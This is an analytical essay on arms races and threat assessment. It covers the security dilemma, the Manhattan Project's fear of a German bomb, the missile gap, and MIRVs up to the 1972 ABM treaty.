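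The two models led to opposite advice during the cold war. According to Baliga and Sjöström, one side wanted the United States to reassure the Soviet Union and the other wanted it to be tough. Baliga and Sjöström cannot settle the argument with their own results, because they assume that mutual distrust is the likely cause of conflict.

Neither model fits every rival. In 1935 Britain agreed to a German navy 35% the size of its own. This would have been a reasonable bargain with a neighbour that feared attack, but Hitler did not intend to keep to it. Jervis acknowledges that understanding the security dilemma can mislead people. The British were inclined to think that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of how they thought the First World War had begun. They therefore followed a policy suited to a Germany that wanted only security, which in Jervis's words "helped destroy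 Europe".

If a rival arms after you have armed, that is poor evidence of whether it is frightened or aggressive, since either kind of state would do so. Useful evidence has to come from behaviour that would differ between the two. Suppose the downstream planners think there is a 20% chance that their neighbour is aggressive. They propose a treaty, which they expect 90% of frightened governments and 80% of aggressive ones to sign. If the neighbour signs, the chance that it is aggressive falls only to 18%. Now suppose they propose open inspection of both countries' factories instead, which 60% of frightened governments would accept but only 10% of aggressive ones. Acceptance lowers the chance to 4%, while refusal raises it to 36%. Even after a refusal, the neighbour is more likely to be frightened than aggressive, because many frightened governments also object to inspections.

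The order of events can help in the same way. A programme that began before the other side had done anything is hard to explain as a reaction, though the government may have feared a third country. If a rival slows down when the other side pauses, or chooses weapons useful only for defence when it could have had others, that is some evidence of a defensive motive. One slowdown proves little, because an aggressor may be buying time.

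Gathering such evidence takes time, and some states can wait longer than others. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could safely wait until an aggressor on the Continent had shown its intentions. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and could not, and it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs. The deterrence model therefore appeals most to vulnerable states, which are also the most likely to alarm others by acting early.

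### Who benefits from the alarm?

The political scientist Jack Snyder, in *Myths of Empire* (1991), explained why countries so often exaggerate the dangers they face. A shipyard or an admiral gains a lot from a new fleet, while each taxpayer loses only a little, so the people who want the fleet work harder and organise better. Groups with different aims also trade support. In Germany before 1914, heavy industry and the navy got battleships and the big landowners got grain tariffs. Together these policies antagonised both Britain and Russia, without any group having to want that outcome.

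Such coalitions need arguments that persuade everyone else. According to Snyder, they typically claim that conquest is easy, that a small loss will set off a chain of larger ones, or that the enemy is dangerous now but will back down if the country is firm. After enough repetition, the next generation of leaders may believe these claims. Jervis also notes that cooperation is especially hard when a military-industrial complex values weapons for their own sake.

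People's motives are weak evidence about whether a threat is real. British shipbuilders stood to profit from alarm about Germany's fleet, but the fleet was still aimed at Britain. People who would have to pay for weapons also have a motive to play threats down. Snyder's argument is a reason to get a second opinion from someone who gains nothing from the programme.

People with nothing to gain from a race make the same mistake. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, points out that leading experts sincerely believed they were in a race and later regretted taking part. It warns against mistaken sprints such as the American response to the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles, but grants that some sprints are justified.

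Jervis traces the sincere version to two linked failures of empathy. Planners know that their own weapons are for defence and assume that the rival knows it too. If the rival objects or arms in response, they conclude that it was planning an attack. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told a Senate committee that the new NATO alliance was aimed solely at armed aggression. He said that any nation that thought the treaty was directed against it should remember the Biblical warning that the guilty flee when nobody is chasing them. He may well have been right about Soviet aims, but his reasoning would also have made an innocent government that felt threatened look guilty.

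Someone who reasons this way will also think that extra weapons cost only money, and that arming is the safe choice when in doubt. The downstream planners can guard against this by writing down, before they start building the rockets, how a harmless neighbour would respond to hearing about them. If it would start building something of its own, they cannot later cite that response as proof that they were right.

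## Was the race for the atomic bomb run against a real rival?

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, began as a precaution against a German bomb. Germany never came close to building one, but the refugee scientists who warned of it had good reason to fear it. Judging them fairly means separating what they could have known at each date from what the Allies learned after Germany's defeat.

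### From fission to the MAUD report

In December 1938 the Berlin chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron. Each split releases energy and, as physicists showed within months, more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that German officials met secretly to discuss fission on 29 April 1939 and immediately started a project in the war office.

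That August, Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible. It added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. The letter achieved little at first. Roosevelt appointed a committee, which asked for 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's account of the project. Ord calculates that the United States spent over a hundred times as much in the last three years of the programme as in the first three.

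The British moved faster. In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out in a few days that a bomb made of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, was feasible. The MAUD Committee (1941), a group of British scientists, then checked the idea and concluded that 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, and that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

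The committee had little evidence about Germany. It knew that the Germans had gone to great trouble to obtain heavy water, which is useful in some reactors, but had come to think that this would not help much with a wartime bomb. It was concerned mainly because any capable physicist was likely to think of the same method. It also gave a reason for the work that did not depend on Germany and would still apply after Germany's defeat. Even if the war ended first, the work would not be wasted, since "no nation would care to risk being caught without a weapon" of such power.

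American scientists reasoned the same way. In 1941 a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton advised in *Report of the Uranium Committee* that "we must not risk giving an enemy nation the advantage" of being first. In June 1942 Compton wrote to Vannevar Bush, who directed American military research, that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence about the German project, so he assumed that the Germans were as clever and well informed as his own side. That was sensible when a mistake could lose the war, though it also happened to support the expansion of his own work.

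By Compton's own timetable, the American bomb would have come a year too late to stop the first German attacks. It might still have shortened the period in which Hitler alone had the weapon, which was a strong argument for going ahead, but the plan offered much less protection than the word "precaution" suggests.

### What was happening in Germany

In December 1941, with the invasion of the Soviet Union going badly, the German government ordered an end to military research that would not produce results in time for the war. The army's ordnance office decided that uranium research fell into this category. It handed the project to a civilian body, the Reich Research Council, in 1942, the same year the Americans went from studying a bomb to building one.

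The physicist Werner Heisenberg kept the German research going with an argument much like Compton's. According to the historian Walker, he told political leaders that Germany had to continue because the Americans were probably working on the same thing. Both sides therefore feared a rival's bomb, but the German authorities thought building one would take too long to matter.

*How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at about $2 billion and the German nuclear budget at about 10 million marks. That was $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate, or one five-hundredth of the American cost. The American workforce reached about 125,000 in mid-1944, and perhaps 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945. Walker counts a few dozen scientists on the German side between 1939 and 1941.

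Historians disagree about how hard the German scientists tried. Walker thinks they made as much progress as they could with what they had, and that the German and American projects were comparable until the summer of 1942. Popp and colleagues reply that the Germans never worked out how a bomb would function. The German army's review of February 1942 was more than 130 pages long but contained no research on the physics of an explosive. Both sides agree that Germany never began the huge industrial effort a bomb required.

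Popp and colleagues rule out a German uranium bomb as far beyond the country's means. They think a determined programme begun by about mid-1940 might have produced a few bombs from plutonium, an artificial element, but consider even that very unlikely. On this view the danger had largely passed by the time the MAUD Committee reported, though nobody in London or Washington could have known it. In the terms Dipert uses for preventive war, the belief in that danger was justified but false.

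The German scientists knew almost nothing about the Manhattan Project. In 1945 Britain held ten of them at Farm Hall, a country house with hidden microphones. In *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein quotes Walther Gerlach, the last administrator of the German project, who said that all the information Germany had received about enemy uranium work was absurd. The American programme therefore did not provoke a German one, and it could not deter one while it remained secret.

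### How the evidence changed

Open scientific journals gave the Allies their first reason to doubt that there was a race. German physicists published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, and a bomb project would have needed several of these physicists. Peierls surveyed this literature and found no sign of a crash programme. In August 1942 he and Klaus Fuchs, another refugee physicist, reported that the latest papers were mostly of minor importance. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, noticed a published German paper that seemed to show ignorance of a crucial point, but he warned that the ignorance might be feigned.

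By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German bomb project was making no significant progress. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but he would not consider the matter settled until someone had explained away every report to the contrary. No spy could meet that standard, because failing to find a bomb project does not prove that none exists.

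In February 1944 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told a few members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. In June he told some of the same people that it *had been* in one.

The best evidence came from the Alsos mission, a unit that followed the Allied armies to seize nuclear papers, materials and scientists. In November 1944 it reached Strasbourg, where German physicists had taken over part of the university. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes the mission's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, who wrote years later that the papers there were "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons. At the time he was less certain and wanted confirmation. The Rider Institute's *Forgotten Creators* (2025) reproduces a March 1945 letter in which Gerard Kuiper, an astronomer with Alsos,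 still feared that the Allies might lose if Germany finished "certain high explosives" in time, though he did not say which explosives he meant.

Germany surrendered in May 1945. The Americans tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July, in the Trinity test, and dropped others on Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. Chatham House's *The atomic bombing of Japan* (2025) puts deaths in the attacks and the following months at 110,000 to 210,000.

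Critics are right that work at Los Alamos sped up after the German surrender removed the reason for it. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that his staff had never worked harder to save time than between the surrender and the use of the bomb. The project as a whole did not speed up; its workforce had peaked nearly a year before the surrender.

Popp and colleagues think that by 1944 the project had so much momentum that stopping was out of the question. This looks like the institutional momentum that Gardiner fears in geoengineering, but there was also a respectable reason to finish. Most of the money had been spent, so finishing would cost little, and a bomb might end the war with Japan sooner. This was a new argument that needed its own defence, because American leaders had justified the weapon as a reply to Hitler's bomb. Japan had about 100 researchers working on nuclear weapons in 1941, but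 it had no bomb and was short of uranium, and American leaders did not think they were racing it.

Groves and his superiors never decided in advance what evidence would make them stop. If they had, they would at least have had to justify to one another, in late 1944, using the bomb on Japan, instead of continuing an almost finished programme.

### Why Rotblat left and others stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience. *Leaving Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes his 1985 essay explaining why he had joined. He had persuaded himself that the Allies needed a bomb to threaten retaliation if Germany used one. He never intended anyone to drop it, even on Germany.

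When Joseph Rotblat reached Los Alamos in 1944 and saw how much work a bomb required, he doubted that Germany could match the effort. The biography *Joseph Rotblat* quotes an interview in which he said he stayed because the Germans might have found a shortcut. Late that year he learned that they had given up on a bomb long before, and he asked to go home.

The security officers produced a file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with atomic secrets. Rotblat says in *Rotblat Account* that he could easily show that parts of it were fabricated, and the chief of intelligence admitted that the file was worthless. But Rotblat had to promise not to discuss his reasons for leaving. He told people that he was worried about his wife in Poland, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. His colleagues therefore never heard his real reasons, which many of them might have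 found persuasive.

The reason scientists most often gave Rotblat for staying was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. They thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide. He was recalling private conversations forty years later, and his account may be unfair to the majority.

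Staying also gave scientists a chance to influence what happened next. In June 1945 a group of Chicago scientists led by James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the bomb to the world before using it on Japan. They warned that a surprise attack would make international control less likely and help start an arms race. Szilard, who had done much to start the project, organised a petition against using the bomb without first offering Japan terms. Neither effort changed the decision to use the bomb.

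### Was the Soviet Union the real target?

Rotblat provides the best-known evidence for the view that the German threat was an excuse and American leaders were really building the bomb against the Soviet Union. He recalled Groves saying at a dinner at Los Alamos in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. No other witness has confirmed the remark, and Rotblat admitted that he did not remember the exact words.

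Groves later said something similar at a 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance. He testified that within about two weeks of taking charge of the project he had regarded Russia as the enemy, and that he had run the project on that basis. This makes Rotblat's story more believable, though an American general in 1954 had good reason to present himself as an early anti-communist. Groves also did not make the decision to build the bomb, and the scientists and officials who argued for building it between 1939 and 1942 wrote about Germany.

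By 1944 there is better evidence that the Soviet Union mattered. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr foresaw a nuclear arms race between East and West, and wanted the Allies to tell Stalin about the bomb before they used it. In September Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea in a secret note and called for steps to ensure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. This shows that they wanted to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union, then an ally, but not that they were building it for use against the Soviets.

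*Performative Violence and the Spectacular Debut of the Atomic Bomb* (Byun and Carson, 2025) argues that American leaders made the bombings spectacular to change how the world saw American power and to gain influence over the post-war order. If this is right, post-war planning helps to explain how the United States used the bomb, but not why it began building one in 1942, when German armies were deep inside Russia and the Allies needed the Soviet Union to survive.

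### What the Soviet bomb owed to the American one

The Soviet Union had an official nuclear programme from 1939 but gave it a much lower priority after Germany invaded in 1941. Spies in Britain passed on the conclusions of the MAUD Committee that autumn. In 1942 a young physicist, Georgy Flerov, wrote to Stalin that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, which suggested to him that the research had become secret. (German physicists had given the opposite impression by continuing to publish.) The Soviet programme revived, but Ord estimates that it had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943.

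Two weeks after the attack on Hiroshima, Stalin expanded the Soviet bomb project into a crash programme with first claim on the country's resources and put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge. The attack had shown more convincingly than any theory could that a bomb would work, since, as the MAUD Committee had pointed out, nobody could test the main principle on a small scale.

Espionage sped up the Soviet bomb project. Fuchs, who had assessed German papers for the British, was a Soviet spy, and in 1945 he handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists copied the design for their first test on 29 August 1949. The historian David Holloway estimates that spying saved them one or two years. Spying could not supply uranium, however. Ord reports that, according to the head of the Soviet programme, ore captured in Germany brought forward the first Soviet plutonium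 reactor by about a year.

In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Walker traces the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals back to a small German research project. He thinks the United States would hardly have spent so much on a futuristic weapon without credible reports of that project, and that it is hard to imagine a comparable Soviet effort without the Manhattan Project and Hiroshima.

This is close to Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, except that the false belief that Germany was racing to build a bomb never came true. The race that followed was with another country. In the formula for weighing a risky response, that race therefore counts towards D, the harm the response does, rather than *a*, the increase in the chance of the original problem. Planners who think only about how the feared rival will react can easily miss this harm.

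A defender can reply that Stalin would have built the bomb eventually. Fission was public knowledge, all five major powers worked on nuclear weapons during the war, and a United States that stopped in 1944 might have faced a Soviet monopoly in the 1950s. Such a monopoly was possible, but the Soviet project, with fifty people working from stolen American plans, was not close to achieving it. The American bomb probably brought the Soviet one forward by years, but it is much more doubtful that the Soviet Union would never have built one otherwise.

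### The plans of 1946

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven proposals for controlling atomic energy between July 1944 and June 1946, beginning with Bohr's. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan of March 1946, named after the two American officials who oversaw it, would have given an international authority ownership of uranium mines and of the dangerous plants, which it would have spread among many countries. The plan was a response to the difficulty of inspection. Much of the work for a power station is the same as the work for a bomb, so inspectors could not easily tell what a government intended. Under the plan, a government that wanted a bomb would have had to seize a plant, which would have warned other countries and given them some time to respond.

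In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations for the American government. He added punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then set up controls.

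Each side's plan required the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own work while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was continuing a secret programme, which it was. At the end of December the United Nations commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Security Council never adopted it.

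A frightened government and an aggressive one could both have refused Baruch's terms, so the refusal is weak evidence about Stalin's motives. Stalin had ordered the crash programme ten months before Baruch spoke, so better terms in 1946 might have made no difference. Bohr's idea of approaching Stalin before Hiroshima may have had a slightly better chance, though his spies had already told him about the bomb, and he knew that his allies were hiding it from him.

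### Why the bomb stayed

The political scientist Matthew Rendall examines how dangerous technology becomes permanent in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the European Journal of International Relations. His summary for an online forum, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, treats the bomb as a case of Collingridge's dilemma. In 1945 leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control or even world government. President Truman was only half persuaded that the danger required it, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built their defences around the bomb.

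Rendall's other explanation is that nuclear weapons appear to make major wars rarer while making the next one far worse. People alive now get most of the benefit, and later generations bear much of the risk. Each government can therefore reasonably hope that disaster will not come in its own time, and can leave the problem to its successors.

He concludes that nuclear weapons are a bad bargain over the long run because people will use them again sooner or later. How likely that is depends on whether the yearly risk falls. A constant risk of 1% a year would mean about a 63% chance of nuclear war over a century. If the risk started at 1% a year but halved every decade, the chance of a nuclear war ever happening would be only about 18%. So the bargain may be less bad than he thinks if governments can keep reducing the risk. The scientists who feared a German bomb in 1941 could not have included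 any of this in their estimates, and they were thinking about a war they expected to end within a few years.

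## What followed when the United States armed against Soviet forces that did not exist?

From 1949 the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons and was working hard on ways to deliver them, as American forecasters correctly judged. But they also credited it with two forces it did not have, and the United States armed against both. The first was a large fleet of long-range missiles at the start of the 1960s, and the second was a nationwide missile defence a few years later.

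### From the bomber gap to the missile gap

The missile forecast grew out of an earlier mistake about bombers. In July 1955 American attachés at a Moscow air display counted 28 of the new Bison bombers. According to a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan, reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Air Force intelligence officers assumed that the display showed about half the bombers built so far, that the factory worked two shifts, and that a second factory would follow. They also assumed that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to destroy American forces and cities, which would take about 500 bombers. In 1956 the official forecast was 500 within four or five years.

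CIA economists then studied the numbers painted on the bombers' tails. Some ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ended in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building bombers in batches of five, while the forecast assumed batches of ten. The economists won the argument in late 1957, but only because the Soviet Union had just tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Analysts decided that the Soviet Union had switched from bombers to missiles. They kept their assumption about Soviet aims and, as Kaplan points out, even the number 500.

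In December 1957 the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have up to ten prototype ICBMs ready for use between mid-1958 and mid-1959 (CIA, 1957). A CIA review (1959) estimated that the Soviet Union would probably have 500 ICBMs in 1962, and possibly in 1961. The United States planned to have only 65 by 1961. This expected Soviet lead became known as the missile gap.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by announcing in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. The evidence from Soviet test flights pointed the other way. By August 1958 American analysts had detected only six. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the American Atlas missile, thought that a new missile needed at least twenty tests, so he concluded that the CIA was missing most of them. The CIA slowly came round to the view that its forecast was wrong. In February 1960 it and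 the other agencies issued a lower one. Figures in Bird and Bird show that it was still far too high:

| Middle of | Actual Soviet launchers | Forecast by the Air Force | Forecast by most agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| 1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| 1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

Army and Navy intelligence officers used the same data and expected the Soviets to have only 50 missiles by mid-1961. Few people believed them, partly because both services competed with the Air Force for money. Strategists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, never saw these dissents. They tested their conclusions against hypothetical Soviet attacks with 150 or 250 missiles and thought they were being cautious.

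According to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* of August 1960, a Soviet force as large as the Air Force expected could cripple most American bomber bases in its first salvo by about mid-1961, and one as large as the CIA expected could do so late that year. A force of the size the Army and Navy expected could devastate cities but could not disarm the United States.

### Four launchers

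The first successful American spy satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that the missile gap was a hoax. By that September, American intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force still thought there had been about 50 in the middle of the year.

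Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND analyst quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, later wrote that the 1961 estimate put the number of Soviet ICBMs at exactly four, compared with about forty American ones. That Soviet figure is correct, but analysts established it only after the estimate.

The agencies worked out that there were so few Soviet ICBMs because the first model was too cumbersome to deploy widely. In about 1958, Soviet leaders had apparently decided to wait for a better one. Meanwhile, they had deployed 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe. America's allies therefore faced a large missile threat throughout the period of the supposed missile gap.

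The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), a talking paper, maintained that the agency's estimates had contributed to the alarm but that the surge in Soviet missile and space flights had caused it. The CIA had an obvious interest in this account, but it has some merit. In 1957 American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev wanted foreigners to believe the worst about Soviet missiles. By 1960 the CIA's forecast was harder to defend, because analysts had spent two years looking for missiles and tests that never appeared.

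### A thousand Minutemen

After Sputnik, the American government started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and in March 1961 he asked Congress for more Polaris missile submarines and double the production capacity for Minuteman, a new ICBM. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had already told reporters that he saw no sign of a gap. By 1966, according to Manteuffel's *An enigma behind the curtain*, the United States had more than 800 Minuteman missiles and another 650 missiles on submarines. In 1967 the Minuteman force reached 1,000 missiles and stopped growing.

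In a speech in San Francisco in September 1967, McNamara said he had been hedging against a build-up that Soviet industry could have carried out, though there was no evidence that Soviet leaders planned one. He said the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information.

This admission is frank but leaves out domestic politics. Kennedy's government settled the final size of the force after satellites had shown that there was no missile gap. The Air Force wanted several thousand ICBMs, and the final number, 1,000, was partly a compromise with its generals and their supporters in Congress. The false forecast probably explains much of the hurry after 1957, but it explains less of the final number. It does not explain why the United States had ICBMs at all, since work on Atlas had begun years before Sputnik.

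Some of what the United States did would have been sensible anyway. The RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in 1959 that the number of missiles on each side mattered less than how many would survive a surprise attack. Minutemen in concrete silos and Polaris missiles under the sea were much harder to destroy than bombers parked on runways, so they gave both sides less reason to shoot first. The Air Force also kept some armed bombers in the air at all times. One collided with a tanker over Spain in 1966 and dropped four hydrogen bombs, two of which scattered plutonium around the village of Palomares. Another crashed in Greenland in 1968. These accidents count toward *D*, the harm done by the response itself.

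### Cuba and the Soviet build-up

The alarm contributed to the Cuban missile crisis in two ways. In December 1957, two months after Sputnik, the United States offered its European allies medium-range missiles to make up for the expected Soviet lead. Khrushchev resented the fifteen that went to Turkey. In October 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, announced publicly that American nuclear forces were far stronger than the Soviet Union's. Khrushchev could no longer benefit from his bluff, and he was falling further behind in actual missiles.

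In May 1962 Khrushchev decided to send medium- and intermediate-range missiles to Cuba. He planned to install 40 launchers there. The Soviet Union had about 38 ICBM launchers at the time, so the plan would have roughly doubled the number of its land-based missiles that could reach the United States. Raymond Garthoff, a historian who advised the State Department during the crisis, thought Khrushchev's main purpose was to correct the imbalance between Soviet and American missile forces. John Lewis Gaddis has given more weight to Khrushchev's wish to protect the Cuban revolution, which the United States had tried to overthrow in 1961. Khrushchev claimed both motives.

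The missile gap was therefore one of several causes of the crisis. Without it, the United States would probably not have put missiles in Turkey, and the American lead would have been smaller. But Khrushchev would still have been behind, because he had chosen not to mass-produce his first ICBM, and he would still have had Cuba to defend.

The effect of the American build-up on the later Soviet one is harder to judge. The Soviet Union had 1,527 ICBM launchers and another 516 launchers on submarines by 1972, according to the CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack*. The United States had 1,054 ICBMs by then. The Soviet Union had therefore gained a lead in ICBMs about ten years later than predicted, and the American build-up may have contributed to it. McNamara thought in 1967 that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one. After the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet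 diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov reportedly told an American negotiator that the Americans would never be able to do this to his country again.

Soviet leaders had already begun developing better ICBMs in about 1958, and American analysts believed in 1961 that they wanted several hundred. According to a 1963 State Department estimate, work on all 18 known ICBM bases had begun before December 1961, almost a year before the Cuban crisis. But those bases had only about 220 launchers, a seventh of the total in 1972. Most of the growth came from later decisions, and according to the same estimate, Soviet planners reconsidered their programme in 1962. The American lead probably made the Soviet force larger, and perhaps made it arrive sooner, but the Soviet Union would have built a large force anyway.

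Wohlstetter complained in 1974 that the usual story of American exaggeration left out the years after the embarrassment of the missile gap, when American officials repeatedly *underestimated* how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would build. In 1965 McNamara said he saw no sign that the Soviet Union was trying to match the American force. It went on to pass the American total, which its leaders would have had little reason to do if they had merely been copying the United States.

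### Several warheads on one missile

McNamara's limit on the number of missiles made it attractive to put more warheads on each one. A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, carries several warheads on a small platform called a bus, which has its own motor and guidance. After the main rocket burns out, the bus adjusts its course and speed before releasing each warhead, so the warheads can hit targets far apart. The National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)* traces the bus to space vehicles that placed several satellites in different orbits, and dates the concept to 1962, by which time weapons laboratories had made hydrogen bombs small enough for one missile to carry several.

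MIRVs are an effective answer to missile defence. An attacker can also use decoys, but a good radar might tell them from real warheads. The only certain method is to send more warheads than the defender has interceptors. In Manteuffel's example, if 100 interceptors protect Moscow, at least 50 of 150 warheads will get through. MIRVs make this much cheaper because one missile carries several warheads.

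American planners had good evidence that the Soviet Union was working on missile defences. A U-2 photographed two huge radars at a test site in 1960, and Soviet scientists set off nuclear explosions at high altitude nearby, apparently to learn whether the blasts could stop incoming warheads. In November 1964 a new interceptor, which the Americans called Galosh, appeared in a Moscow parade. By then workers had begun building large launch sites around the capital. The system was real but small. The Soviet Union planned 128 interceptors and installed only 64.

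### The mystery at Tallinn

American planners worried more about a system that seemed to be spreading across the whole Soviet Union. In July 1964 a satellite photographed an unfamiliar missile site under construction near Tallinn, in Soviet Estonia, and a similar one further east. Neither had any missiles or radars yet. The Soviet Union eventually built more than 100 such sites with 18 to 30 launchers each, or at least 1,800 launchers. If each could stop even an occasional warhead, the system might have weakened American deterrence.

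In November 1964, McNamara's department decided to develop MIRVs. A few weeks later, the intelligence agencies wrote that it was too early to judge what the Tallinn sites were for.

In 1966 photographs of the Tallinn system seemed to show a missile with three boosters and no wings, which suggested an interceptor meant for use in space. The next year the CIA realised that a shadow had confused its analysts and that the missile had wings, so it was meant for use within the atmosphere. The radars resembled those of older anti-aircraft systems, and there were no stores for the nuclear warheads that an interceptor was thought to need. The CIA concluded in August 1967 that the system could shoot down only aircraft and cruise missiles. The head of Air Force intelligence disagreed, and suggested that unidentified Soviet radar signals might be guiding the missiles against warheads. The last official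 dissent ended in 1971.

The CIA was right. Manteuffel suggests that Soviet planners may have designed the system to counter the B-70, a fast, high-flying American bomber. The United States had cancelled the B-70 before the first site appeared, so the Soviet Union may also have been preparing for a force that did not exist.

### The 1972 treaty

The Tallinn mistake cannot explain where MIRVs came from, though it is the best evidence that they were a response to an imaginary threat. *MIRV*, a declassified history that Buchonnet (1976) wrote at a nuclear weapons laboratory, says they were adopted mainly to get through missile defences and to hit a growing list of targets. *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study of the decision, argues that the growing list of targets was the earlier reason. It quotes John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, who told Congress in 1968 that planners in 1961 and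 1962 had found they had more targets than missiles. Foster had a motive to say this, because he was defending the programme and a reason unconnected with Soviet defences made it harder to cancel. But his dates fit other evidence that engineers were discussing MIRVs two years before anyone saw the Tallinn site.

The expected Soviet missile defence was still useful to McNamara. His generals wanted more missiles and an American missile defence, and he could use MIRVs to argue against both. MIRVs would multiply warheads without adding missiles and show that missile defences were futile. Manteuffel adds that many officers had disliked MIRVs because they saw them as a way to save money, but accepted them once Tallinn seemed to require more warheads on the same number of missiles. Expecting a Soviet defence probably brought MIRV deployment forward by a few years.

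The United States first flight-tested MIRVs in August 1968, a year after the CIA had dismissed the Tallinn threat. *Col. Wood's Papers on the ABM Study*, a 1969 memorandum, notes that the country had already built or planned enough to overwhelm a far larger defence than intelligence analysts then expected. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both countries to suspend new strategic weapons. The first MIRVed Minuteman missiles entered service that June.

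On 26 May 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It prohibited nationwide missile defences and allowed each country two sites with at most 100 interceptors each, which a 1974 protocol reduced to one site. It also prohibited giving anti-aircraft missiles the ability to stop strategic warheads, the ability the Air Force had feared at Tallinn. After this, overcoming a nationwide Soviet missile defence was no longer a reason to have MIRVs.

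Deployment continued for several reasons. A separate agreement signed the same day froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit warheads, so MIRVs were now the easiest way to expand. Supporters also wanted insurance in case the Soviet Union abandoned the treaty. *The Origin of MIRV* quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who recalled officials arguing that the Soviet Union would never accept a ban on something only the Americans had tested.

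The negotiators had discussed a ban in 1970, and each side proposed terms that suited it. The United States proposed to prohibit testing and deployment, with inspectors at missile sites. The Soviet Union proposed to prohibit production and deployment but allow testing, which would have let it catch up. Before 1968, a ban on testing would have been much easier to agree on, and each side could have monitored it by watching the other's test flights. After successful tests, satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside each missile.

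By the late 1970s the United States had three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman missiles and more than 5,000 on submarines. The Soviet Union's only missile defence, around Moscow, had 64 interceptors.

### Two hundred missiles against a thousand

The Soviet Union deployed its own land-based MIRVs in the mid-1970s. Its missiles were much bigger than Minuteman, so they could carry more warheads. The largest, the SS-18, carried up to ten, and new guidance tested in 1977 made it accurate enough to threaten concrete silos.

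Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and one warhead has a 70% chance of destroying a silo. If every missile has a single warhead, an attacker that fires all 1,000 destroys 700. It then has no missiles left while its victim has 300, so striking first would be foolish.

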